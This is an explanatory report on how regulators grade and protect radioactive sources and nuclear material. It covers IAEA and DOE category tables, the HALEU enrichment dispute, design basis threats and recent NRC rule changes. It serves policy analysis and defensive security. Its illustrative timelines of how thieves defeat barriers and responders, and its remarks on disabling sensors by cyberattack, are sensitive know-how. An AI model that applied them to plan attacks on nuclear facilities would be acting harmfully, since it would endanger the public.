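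The NRC is now proposing to relax the rule. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of NRC regulations in May 2025, and NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) sets out the changes for radioactive sources:

| Duty | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestigate people with unescorted access | Every 10 years | No fixed requirement |
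| Give refresher security training | Every year | Every 3 years |
| Coordinate with local police | Every year | Every 3 years |
| Verify that Category 2 material is present | Every week | No fixed requirement |
| Maintain and test security equipment under a set programme | Required | Not required |
| Keep continuous and backup communications | Required | Not required |

Holders would still have to repeat the training after significant changes to their security programme, and contact the police again after changes that make the material more vulnerable.

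The NRC's best evidence is that no ten-year reinvestigation since 2013 has led a licence holder to withdraw someone's access. This suggests that reinvestigations find little, but it does not show whether the prospect of one deters misconduct. The NRC also argues that weekly verification is unnecessary because workers handle many Category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, every day. This argument is less persuasive for a source that sits in storage for months.

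The argument for dropping the testing programme is weaker. The NRC expects normal operation to reveal faults in security equipment, but an intrusion sensor can fail without anyone noticing until someone breaks in. Holders would still have to detect intruders, but they would no longer need a set programme for checking that they can.

The proposal would change the required controls without moving any source to a different category. The public comment period closed on 11 May 2026. In *60-Day Extension to Review Proposed Regulation Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection*, Mulligan (2026) had asked for more time on behalf of a conference of state radiation regulators. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

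### The dispute over Category 3

Part 37 has no equivalent of security level C, because it stops at Category 2. The US National Source Tracking System also records only Category 1 and 2 sources. The NRC counted about 5,200 Category 3 sources in a single survey around 2008, and the National Academies committee found no current estimate.

The argument for controlling these sources less strictly is that they are less likely to cause severe early injuries. The committee replied that weaker security and the absence of tracking leave them vulnerable to theft and unauthorized sales, and it recommended phasing them into the database. Grouping small sources can also raise their category. Four typical brachytherapy sources, each with a ratio of 2.8, have a combined ratio of 11.2, which puts them in Category 2.

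The NRC has considered stricter rules several times. It worked on a rule to expand the tracking system but discontinued the project (NRC, 2016). In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated how regulators license radioactive material. The NRC then set up a working group to reconsider tracking and to assess whether someone could collect enough Category 3 sources to reach a Category 2 quantity.

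In December 2022 the agency's staff proposed a more limited measure. In *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to approve a proposed rule on Category 3 transfers. Before transferring a source, a seller would have had to confirm the buyer's licence through an NRC system or with the authority that issued it. This would have made it harder to buy a source without a valid licence, but would not have tracked the source afterwards. The plan had lapsed by April 2024, when NRC (2024) described what it "would have" required. The 2026 proposal covers only Categories 1 and 2, so it would not close the gap for Category 3.

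## Nuclear material categories, attractiveness and self-protecting radiation

Nuclear material categories grade the danger that someone could use stolen plutonium or uranium in a nuclear explosive. Radioactive source categories grade a different danger. Fresh highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and would barely harm the person carrying it, yet a few kilograms belong in the highest nuclear material category. These categories do not cover a caesium source that could kill a thief within an hour, because caesium is not nuclear material.

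The categories come from a table in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually cited by its document number, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The recommendations do not bind states on their own, but many trade agreements make them binding. *Developments in the IAEA’s Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (2010), by the Australian regulators Everton, Bayer and Carlson, reports that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require the parties to apply them, and that American and Canadian agreements have similar terms.

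### Isotope, enrichment and mass

Uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. For enriched uranium, the table counts the mass of uranium-235, not the mass of the whole batch. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces the limits for unirradiated material:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
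|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10% but under 20% | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched above natural but under 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |

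Reactors can produce uranium-233 from thorium. The table exempts plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. The IAEA asks only for "prudent management practice" with quantities too small for Category III and with natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium.

Suppose a fuel company stores 30 kilograms of uranium. At 20% enrichment, it contains 6 kilograms of uranium-235 and is in Category I. At 19%, it contains 5.7 kilograms and is in Category III. At 9%, it contains 2.7 kilograms, which is too little for any category. The table sets no upper limit on the quantity in Category II for uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, so a hundred tonnes at 19% would be in the same category as sixty kilograms.

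Chemical form and dilution do not affect the category. Three kilograms of plutonium are in Category I whether they are a lump of metal, a powder, or spread through drums of residue that a thief would have to process for months.

The table also covers only theft. In a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, Matter (2010) explains that states had no agreed table for sabotage. Each state decides what release of radiation would be unacceptable and grades its protection accordingly. A power reactor can therefore need heavy protection against sabotage even if its fresh fuel is only in Category III.

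### How the requirements build up

Protection requirements accumulate. Matter lists a general set, then a set for all three categories, a further set for Categories I and II, and a final set for Category I alone. A site that moves up a category keeps its existing measures and adds to them. The NRC applies the same principle to material in storage during international transport:

| Category | Storage requirement |
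|---|---|
| III | An area with controlled access |
| II | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few, controlled entrances |
| I | The Category II measures, plus entry only for people whose trustworthiness the authorities have established, and guards in close communication with response forces |

Revision 5 arranges the requirements for fixed sites as nested areas. Category III material belongs at least in a limited access area, and Everton and colleagues expect the ordinary site fence to be enough for this at most facilities. Category II material belongs in a protected area, which has stronger barriers and intrusion detection, and Category I material belongs in an inner area within the protected area. Revision 5 also lists mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, as a way to test the protection of Category I material.

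As with radioactive sources, the category alone sets the default controls. The required strength of the barriers and guards then depends on the adversary the state expects them to face.

### Radiation as a barrier to theft

Fuel that has been in a reactor is intensely radioactive. A thief who wants to avoid radiation injury needs heavy shielding and lifting equipment, which make the theft slower and easier to notice. Regulators call such material self-protecting and count its radiation as part of its protection.

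Under an IAEA rule dating from 1977, a state may lower irradiated fuel by one category while its unshielded dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre, provided the fuel was in Category I or II before irradiation because of its original fissile content. Fuel containing 15 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment could therefore move from Category I to Category II after use in a research reactor. The NRC's copy of the table classes irradiated material at or below that dose rate as unirradiated.

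Irradiation raises, rather than lowers, the recommended category of ordinary power reactor fuel. This fuel is enriched to less than 10%, so it is at most in Category III when fresh, but the table recommends Category II once it has been irradiated. By then the reactor has turned some of the uranium into plutonium, which the fresh fuel did not contain. The IAEA based this entry on international transport, and a state may choose a different category for domestic use and storage.

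Crediting radiation as protection against theft puts a protective measure into what is otherwise a hazard scale. This is partly justified because nobody can switch the radiation off or forget to apply it. But how well it protects the fuel depends on how long a thief stays nearby and how much harm the thief will accept, neither of which is a property of the fuel.

At the threshold, a person standing one metre away for ten minutes receives about 0.17 gray. A full hour gives only 1 gray, which may cause nausea some hours later but would not normally stop someone from working. The dose is higher closer to the fuel, and many used fuel assemblies are far above the threshold. But a dose rate that would deter an ordinary criminal may not stop a determined thief before the theft is over. Lowering the category makes this worse, because it can remove barriers and guards that would keep the thief near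 the fuel for longer.

American national laboratories have examined the threshold more than once. *Special Nuclear Material Self-Protection Criteria Investigation*, a Los Alamos study, looked at research and test reactors whose fuel was exempt from most US physical security requirements if it gave off more than 100 rem per hour at three feet, roughly the IAEA's threshold. This exemption relaxed security requirements much more than a drop of one category would have. It also gave operators a reason to keep their fuel radioactive enough to qualify, and the study considered how doing so would affect reactor operation, fuel shipments and unusual events. In 2005, Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed how radiation affects human performance and found that disabling a person quickly takes far more radiation than fuel at the threshold gives off.

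The credit also fades as the fuel decays. Suppose a used fuel assembly gives 4 gray per hour at one metre, almost all of it from caesium-137. After one half-life, about 30 years, the dose rate is 2 gray per hour, and after two it is 1, the level at which the credit ends. Almost all the plutonium or enriched uranium remains. Decay can therefore raise the category of used nuclear fuel, even though it can lower that of a radioactive source. Lightly used fuel from a research reactor may lose the credit much sooner, and its owner must then pay for stronger protection for fuel that may have been untouched for decades.

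### What regulators did about the threshold

In Revision 5, the IAEA kept the 1 gray threshold but advised states to consider carefully whether to lower the category if the adversary they plan for would carry on despite the radiation. States should take into account the dose needed to incapacitate that adversary before the theft is complete. Everton and colleagues thought this advice could affect security systems more than any other change in the revision. A facility whose fuel moved back from Category II to Category I might need significant new equipment and infrastructure. Because the IAEA left the decision to each state, two countries can still put identical fuel in different categories.

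In the United States, the NRC documented extra security measures at research and test reactors in 2002 and 2003, after the September 2001 attacks. It then started a broader revision of its rules for nuclear material. In 2010 its commissioners partly approved a staff request to develop new categories that considered how attractive a material would be to a thief. The NRC published a draft regulatory basis in June 2014 and a final one in April 2015, but the commissioners told staff to suspend the work a year later.

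*Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (Harris and Rivers, 2016) describes the aim of the rulemaking as equivalent protection for the same material, regardless of which facility holds it. This would have addressed a weakness in the American system, in which the type of facility can matter as much as the material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later returned to the subject and invited comments on a draft revised basis (NRC, 2019). In February 2026, it dropped three other proposed rules to strengthen security for used fuel and a future underground repository. Its reasons included new priorities under President Trump's executive order, according to *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026).

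### The Department of Energy's attractiveness levels

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, has long used a more detailed table for its own material. Its order on nuclear material control and accountability calls this the graded safeguards table, where "safeguards" means the measures a site uses to control and account for its material.

The DOE first gives the material an attractiveness level from A to E, according to how readily someone could turn it to use in an explosive device. The level and the quantity together determine the category, which runs from I to IV. For plutonium, the traditional table has these limits, in kilograms:

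| Attractiveness level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assembled weapons and test devices | Any quantity | – | – | – |
| B: pure products, such as metal | 2 or more | 0.4 to under 2 | 0.2 to under 0.4 | Under 0.2 |
| C: high-grade material, such as oxide | 6 or more | 2 to under 6 | 0.4 to under 2 | Under 0.4 |
| D: low-grade material, such as some process residues | – | 16 or more | 3 to under 16 | Under 3 |
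| E: all other material, such as very dilute solutions | – | – | – | Any reportable quantity |

Four kilograms of plutonium can belong in any of the four categories, depending on its form. As metal, it is at attractiveness level B and in Category I. It is in Category II as oxide, Category III in low-grade residues, and Category IV in a very dilute solution. In the IAEA's table, all four batches would be in Category I if they were unirradiated.

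The finer grading lets a site concentrate its guards on the material that a thief could use soonest. A site cleaning up old drums of residue also avoids paying for the protection that pure metal requires. But the attractiveness levels depend on an assumption about how difficult a thief would find the processing. The assumption is reasonable for a small group that needs to work quickly, but weaker for a group with skilled chemists, a hidden workshop and plenty of time. It matters less if guards can recover the material soon after a theft.

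The IAEA's table makes no such assumption, so it is more cautious about dilute and impure plutonium. It is also easier to apply across many countries, because an inspector needs only the isotope, enrichment, mass and dose rate. The DOE's traditional table is also more lenient for uranium just below 20% enrichment. It puts all such uranium at level E, and so in Category IV regardless of quantity, while the IAEA puts it in Category II at 10 kilograms or more of uranium-235.

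### Putting a number on attractiveness

People can disagree about which materials are "high-grade" or "low-grade", especially with new fuels. *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles for Various Proliferation and Theft Scenarios* (Bathke et al., 2012) presents a numerical measure that combines the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, the heat the material gives off and its radiation dose rate. A second version also accounts for neutron emission, which matters more to a state with little technical experience.

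The main dispute concerned reprocessing, in which a plant chemically separates used fuel so that some of it can go back into reactors. Supporters of several new methods proposed leaving the plutonium mixed with other elements, hoping the mixture would be so unattractive to a thief or a government seeking weapons that it would need less protection than pure plutonium. The measure gave both sides a common test. Bathke and colleagues found that the added elements could make the material less convenient to use, but that none of the mixtures they examined justified relaxing security or international inspection.

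The measure is narrower than its name suggests, because it grades the material as it would be at the point of use and leaves out the difficulty of stealing and processing it. The DOE's levels depend mostly on the difficulty of processing, so the two methods can rank the same materials differently without either being wrong.

### The dispute over fuel just below 20%

High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, is uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Today's commercial reactors typically use fuel enriched to 3–5%, but many designers of small and advanced reactors want HALEU, usually at 19.75%. That is just below 20%, the enrichment at which 5 kilograms of uranium-235 become enough for Category I.

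Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in "The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" (*Science*) that the category is too low. They estimated from unclassified data that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon, and that a single reactor might contain enough of it. They proposed restricting power reactor fuel to below 10% or 12%. If reactors use higher enrichments, they want security-relevant quantities moved to Category I, where the objective is to prevent theft rather than only to detect it early, as in Category II.

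Kemp and colleagues base part of their case on the history of the 20% limit. In 1954 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied the usefulness of various enrichments. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium below 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% could be used in large enough quantities. It therefore allowed exports up to 20% only in limited quantities. Its later security rules for domestic users exempted uranium below 20% in any quantity, and in 1979 the NRC adopted 20% as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. The reasons for ignoring quantity remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that HALEU was then rare outside research reactors, each of which held too little to matter, and that regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors implausible.

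That explanation no longer fits the planned reactors. The US government is funding more than ten designs whose cores would contain from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. These quantities give even readers who doubt the 12% estimate a reason to question a table that never places 19.75% uranium in Category I, regardless of the amount.

Critics responded within months. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument about weapons unconvincing in several respects. They also complained that Kemp and colleagues had almost completely dismissed the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology, and argued that regulators should set the maximum enrichment by weighing useful peaceful applications against the risk that weapons will spread. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which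 represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, disputed the article in an open letter to *Science* but acknowledged the need to keep evaluating the risks.

The objection about cost applies most strongly to a ban on higher enrichments, because some planned reactors could not run without HALEU. It is weaker against reclassifying large quantities of HALEU as Category I, since companies could still use the fuel if they paid to protect it, though that could be expensive for a small reactor at a remote site. HALEU fuel is also bulkier than highly enriched uranium containing the same amount of uranium-235, so a thief would have more to carry. A high mass threshold for Category I would account for this, just as the table already has different Category II thresholds for different enrichments.

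The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American weapons stockpile, said that the original article, the society's letter and the reply to that letter all recommended that it evaluate the risk. In January 2025 its administrator, Jill Hruby, said the agency was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that she named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors. The IAEA's table uses only enrichment and quantity for fresh uranium fuel, so an assessment that used all four factors would be closer to the DOE's approach.

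Changing the table itself would be slow. In 1989 the IAEA noted that several member states wanted it reviewed as soon as possible, but Revision 5 kept the table from Revision 4. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material has a similar table taken from the 1977 recommendations, and many supply agreements depend on the IAEA's version.

### The American proposal of June 2026

The NRC (2026) has proposed stronger controls for Category II material without changing the category itself. The current requirements for this material date from 1979. After 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel facilities with Category I or Category III quantities, but it developed no specific measures for Category II because only research and test reactors held such quantities at the time. Companies that want to make or use HALEU in bulk would therefore fall under Category II rules that were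 not strengthened along with the others.

The proposal would require holders at fixed sites to detect theft promptly, whereas the current standard is early detection. They would also have to delay the theft of bulk quantities, analyse their site's weaknesses, and compensate for security equipment that fails or works poorly in bad weather. The commissioners could add or remove requirements for a particular facility, which would make protection more responsive to local conditions but move away from the earlier aim of protecting the same material equally everywhere. Existing holders would not have to change their programmes, because the NRC considers that their approved plans already meet the new objectives.

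The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman is director of nuclear power safety, welcomed the HALEU provision as a "bright spot" in a rule it otherwise opposes. Its statement, *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), treats the provision as recognition that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. The NRC puts more emphasis on flexibility for companies and enabling new reactors.

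The stronger Category II rules would not apply to HALEU kept inside the protected area of a power reactor licensed by a newer route, because the proposal would extend an existing exemption to these reactors. The NRC reasons that the plant's own security rules are more stringent. But the same proposal would relax those rules by removing the minimum of ten armed responders and allowing some plants, with the commissioners' approval, to rely entirely on police or other outside forces. It would also reduce the security exercises required each year at Category I facilities from four to at most three.

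The comment period closed on 27 July 2026. Three months later, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order was a different rule, which lets applicants use test data from government reactor projects.

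## How a design basis threat sets the protection a category needs

A steel door might delay a burglar with a crowbar for half an hour and a trained team with explosives for less than a minute. The category of the nuclear material behind the door does not determine which of them it has to stop. Category I calls for more barriers and guards than Category III, but how thick the barriers should be and how many guards are enough depend on who might attack.

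Regulators decide how much protection a category needs by using a design basis threat, an official description of the adversary that a site's protection must be able to stop. It covers the number of attackers, their weapons, tools and skills, and any help from insiders. A state can strengthen or relax protection by revising the design basis threat, without changing its category tables.

### From intelligence to a design basis threat

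The process in the IAEA's *National nuclear security threat assessment, design basis threats and representative threat statements* (2021) begins with a national threat assessment, in which intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, customs officers and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might steal material or sabotage a site. They check how credible the information is, then record each adversary's motives, intentions and capabilities. The IAEA also wants them to consider credible capabilities that no group has yet demonstrated, because a security system designed only for known threats might fail against later ones.

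The authority responsible for the design basis threat then screens the adversaries in the assessment. It can drop those who cannot cause unacceptable harm, and those who can but have neither motive nor intention. The IAEA urges caution about excluding a highly capable group only because it seems uninterested. It also advises against excluding a group because the site's existing security would defeat it. If the design basis threat left that group out, the operator could remove the measures that would stop it. For the same reason, regulators grade hazards as if no protection were in place.

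Next, the authority sorts the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and gives each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together. Suppose one known group has twenty members with rifles and another has three members who are expert with explosives. Combining the worst attributes of each would describe a group of twenty explosives experts, which may not exist.

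The authority then adjusts the result for policy. It may assume a more capable adversary because intelligence is uncertain or because it wants the protection to still work in ten years. It may assume a less capable one to limit cost. The IAEA suggests weighing the facility's benefit to society against the harm an attack could do and the cost of preventing it, and comparing that cost with what the country spends on protecting other dangerous assets, such as chemicals. A design basis threat therefore combines a forecast of who will attack with a judgement about how much protection is worth paying for.

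Before finalizing the description, the authority tailors it to the site's location, design and local threats, and considers comments from the affected organizations. The IAEA publishes a model design basis threat as a form with blanks for details such as the number of attackers and whether they are willing to die. Each state fills in its own values and should protect them as sensitive information.

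### Threats beyond the design basis

The state also uses the design basis threat to set the strongest adversary an operator must be ready for, which may be weaker than the strongest one that exists. Above that level, the state takes over the main responsibility for stopping an attack, because an operator's guards may be too few or too lightly equipped. The operator may still have to help or to limit the damage. Setting the level lower saves the operator money but leaves the police and armed forces with more threats to handle.

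The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the design basis threat regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and after any event that changes the threat. For sudden changes, it recommends agreeing in advance on extra measures for elevated threat levels. A site can then add patrols for a week without changing the category of its material.

### Representative threat statements

Writing a design basis threat takes expertise and access to intelligence, and the effort can be hard to justify for less dangerous material. The IAEA recommends using one to protect against theft of Category I nuclear material and against sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. It suggests considering one for other material if the threat assessment identifies a group that intends to attack or a highly capable group whose intentions are unclear, or if there is too little reliable information.

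A state can use a representative threat statement instead of a design basis threat. The authority still screens adversaries, compiles their attributes and adjusts for policy, but less rigorously and perhaps with fewer organizations involved. It does not tailor the result to a particular site. A regulator might use one such statement to write rules for all Category 1 radioactive sources in use or storage. This takes fewer resources, but the rules are then based on the same adversary for an irradiator in a guarded hospital and one in an isolated building.

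### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A regulator can turn its description of the adversary into requirements in two main ways. Prescriptive rules list the measures a site must have, such as a particular fence, lock and alarm. Performance-based rules set an objective, such as preventing theft by the adversary in the design basis threat, and leave the operator to design a system that achieves it. IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* compares the two:

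| | Prescriptive | Performance-based |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator receives | A list of measures | Objectives and sensitive threat information |
| How the regulator checks | Compares the site with the list | Reviews analyses and tests of the whole system |
| Main advantage | Simple to apply and inspect | Fits the site |
| Main demand | The regulator must choose sufficient measures | Regulator and operator both need security expertise |

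An operator can install every measure that prescriptive rules require and still leave a weakness that the regulator did not foresee. The IAEA points out that under such rules the operator is responsible only for keeping each measure working, while the state is responsible for whether the measures are sufficient.

Performance-based rules adapt better to an unusual site, and according to IAEA guidance on radioactive sources, regulators need to rewrite them less often when new threats appear. Their success depends on an accurate design basis threat and realistic tests. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined both at American plants and concluded that a plant could essentially defend itself only against attacks resembling the design basis threat.

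GAO staff also watched three of the NRC's force-on-force inspections, which use mock attacks. At one, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed the evening's targets to the guards. One plant used volunteers without security backgrounds to monitor the participants. Each exercise ended once the guards stopped the attackers, so if they did so at the outer defences, the inner ones were not tested.

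Regulators often combine the two kinds of rule. They may set performance objectives for the most dangerous material and list required measures for the rest, or prescribe background checks everywhere and let operators design their own barriers.

### The timely-detection condition

To stop a theft in time, a site has to meet the same condition as for radioactive sources:

delay remaining after the alarm > assessment time + response time

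An alarm needs assessment because a sensor cannot distinguish a thief from a stray animal. In the IAEA definition reproduced in Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2011), detection begins when something senses a suspicious act and is complete only after someone has assessed the cause of the alarm.

Suppose staff at a plutonium store need two minutes to assess an alarm and responders need nine minutes to arrive, for a total of eleven. These illustrative figures show how long two different thieves would take after setting off an alarm at the fence, in minutes:

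| Step | Thief with power tools | Thief with explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 1 | 1 |
| Get through the outer door | 5 | 1 |
| Open the vault | 6 | 2 |
| Take the plutonium and leave | 3 | 3 |
| Total delay | 15 | 7 |

Suppose responders take nine minutes to reach a building that holds plutonium. They would arrive in time to stop a thief who needs 13 minutes to steal it, but a thief with explosives who needs only five would leave four minutes before they arrived. If the design basis threat includes explosives, the operator must add more than four minutes of delay or bring the response time below five minutes, perhaps by stationing responders on site. Performance-based rules allow either solution.

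A saboteur willing to die does not need the three minutes a thief would take to remove the plutonium and leave. With power tools, the saboteur would reach the material after twelve minutes, only one minute after responders arrive.

Sensors can also miss an intruder, so planners estimate the chance of an alarm that comes in time. A second sensor, on the store's outer door, could detect the thief with power tools when 14 minutes of work remain, which is early enough. A sensor on the vault would leave nine minutes, which is too late. If the fence and door sensors each have an 80% chance of detecting the thief and fail independently, the chance that at least one detects the thief is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The chance is lower if one fault can disable both.

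### Theft and sabotage in American rules

The NRC's regulation 10 CFR 73.1 sets separate design basis threats for radiological sabotage and for the theft of large quantities of material usable in a nuclear weapon. Power reactors must protect against the sabotage threat. According to GAO, the design basis threat for facilities with weapons-usable material is stricter. The NRC reasoned that the theft of enough material for a weapon could do much more harm than sabotage at a reactor, and that thieves would need greater capabilities than saboteurs because they would have to get out as well as in.

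The argument about consequences has little to do with how capable the adversaries are, since the same terrorist groups exist whichever building they might attack. By assuming a stronger adversary for more dangerous material, the NRC requires the operator to be ready for a larger share of those groups. Hazard therefore affects protection twice, through the category's list of requirements and through the strength of the assumed attacker.

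The NRC issued its first design basis threat for power plants in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb and expanded the list of weapons. Plants had until 29 October 2004 to put new security plans into effect. They added barriers, detection equipment and guards, and the industry's association said all its security improvements since the attacks had cost more than $1.2 billion. The revision greatly strengthened protection but did not move any uranium or plutonium into a different category.

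### The dispute over the 2003 revision

GAO found the NRC's process generally logical but criticized how the agency reached some of its decisions. In January 2003, NRC threat analysts were still studying the intelligence when they sent a draft of the design basis threat to the industry, federal agencies and state authorities. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year.

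The analysts then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several of the weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners later removed that weapon and one other. In their written votes, one commissioner attributed the two weapons to an "enemy of the United States", and a 1967 rule does not require plants to defend against such an enemy. Another wanted staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against those weapons.

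GAO concluded that the process made it appear that the NRC had changed the threat to suit what the industry considered affordable. It recommended that a separate office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what private guards can reasonably be expected to face. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and told Congress that the report detailed inappropriate industry influence (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

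The NRC replied that it made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the industry's objections. It said it had consulted and analysed at the same time to act quickly after the attacks, and had since returned to doing one after the other. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that the reasons for their decisions were already in their voting records. GAO answered that the memorandum recording the decision contained no reason for removing the two weapons, and that the commissioners had used different criteria from one another.

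GAO's criticism of the order of the steps is convincing. The IAEA's process also considers cost, but only after analysts have listed the credible adversaries, so a reader can see which ones the authority removed and why. When the same analysts assess the threat and hear objections about cost, the objections may already have influenced their list. In a later update on its recommendations, GAO reported that the NRC had moved responsibility for industry comments to other branches.

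Outsiders cannot check whether the final design basis threat was adequate, because the NRC keeps the number of attackers and the list of weapons secret. This secrecy is necessary, but it makes the design basis threat harder to scrutinize than a published category table. Congress partly addressed this in 2005 by ordering the NRC to write a less detailed version as a public rule. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS 2006), the draft added water vehicles, vehicle bombs coordinated with other attacks, and a more flexible description of insiders. The NRC issued the final rule in 2007.

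### Insiders

The timely-detection condition works poorly against an employee with a key, who can pass the barriers in seconds without setting off an alarm. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that insiders took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In 2014, an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person. Belgium then expanded surveillance and made wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work.

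Such rules make it more likely that a colleague will notice a theft. Regular accounting of the material helps detect an employee who removes a little at a time over months. Revision 5 of the IAEA's recommendations calls for accounting for this purpose, but NTI considers its treatment of insiders too limited. The IAEA is revising the document, and NTI wants the new version to recommend national or site programmes dedicated to insider threats.

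Background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations are meant to keep dangerous people out. In 2003, the NRC commissioners added a provision to the design basis threat that such a screening programme can reduce the likelihood that an insider will take an active part in an attack. The description of the threat therefore gives credit for a control, much as the nuclear material categories give credit for radiation as a barrier. This is reasonable while the programme works well, but if screening deteriorates, the design basis threat may understate the danger from an insider. The NRC proposal of June 2026 would revise the drug and alcohol testing rules, partly to make them more efficient.

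### Drones and cyberattacks

In 2003, NRC staff recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air in the design basis threat, because terrorists had rarely used this method against fixed sites. Drones have since made attacks from the air cheaper and easier. NTI cites attempted drone attacks on nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East. In its 2021 guidance, the IAEA tells states to consider drones and other weapons operated from a distance. Fences and vault doors do little to delay a drone that damages equipment from above, so defense depends more on stopping the drone or strengthening the equipment.

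According to the same guidance, a cyberattack alone is very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, but it could help thieves by switching off sensors, delaying an alarm or creating false access credentials. In the plutonium store, an attack that disabled the fence and door sensors would leave only the vault sensor, which gives its alarm too late. The American rule includes cyberattacks in both design basis threats, and NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) include a revised guide on cybersecurity programmes for power reactors.

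Attacks by states are harder to fit into the scheme. NTI argues that security planners must account for them because governments now deliberately target energy infrastructure, including nuclear facilities. Design basis threats usually leave such attacks to the armed forces, which is sensible for a missile strike. Responsibility is less clear when a government sponsors a small group or a cyberattack, because the operator may be the first to notice the attack and the only one able to respond in time.

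### American changes since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks" (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The NRC presented its June 2026 proposal as a move from prescriptive to performance-based rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The UCS replied that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money and the changes would make plants more vulnerable to attack.

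Both descriptions could be accurate, because a performance-based rule can save money by removing measures that add little or by allowing a weaker defence that nobody has tested properly. The proposal to drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let some plants rely on outside forces shows what such a test would have to cover. If the plutonium store replaced its responders with police who needed 20 minutes to arrive, assessment and response would take 22 minutes. The thief with power tools needs 15 minutes, so the operator would have to add more than seven minutes of delay to keep the same standard of protection. Inspectors would also need evidence that the police could reliably arrive in 20 minutes with enough people and equipment to stop the adversary in the design basis threat.

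## Adding up items that each fall below a threshold

A room full of weak radioactive sources can hold as much activity as one strong source, even though each weak source belongs in a low category. Drums of chemicals and small batches of plutonium raise the same problem. Regulators deal with it by aggregation. They add up items that each fall below a threshold and apply the stricter controls if the total reaches it.

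Adding raw quantities would not work for a mixed stock, because a gram of one substance can be as dangerous as a kilogram of another. Most rules therefore divide each quantity, *q*, by the threshold for that substance, *T*, and add the fractions:

*q*₁/*T*₁ + *q*₂/*T*₂ + *q*₃/*T*₃ + … ≥ 1

The stricter controls apply once the sum reaches 1, so half of one threshold plus half of another counts as a full threshold. Regimes differ in what they add and in how wide an area they count:

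| Regime | What the holder adds | Where the holder counts | What the total decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive sources | Activity | Behind one physical barrier | Category, and so the default security level |
| Chemical sites in the EU | Tonnes, in three separate sums | The whole site under one operator | Whether major-accident law applies, and which tier |
| Chemical mixtures | Percentage of each toxic ingredient | One mixture | Hazard category on the label |
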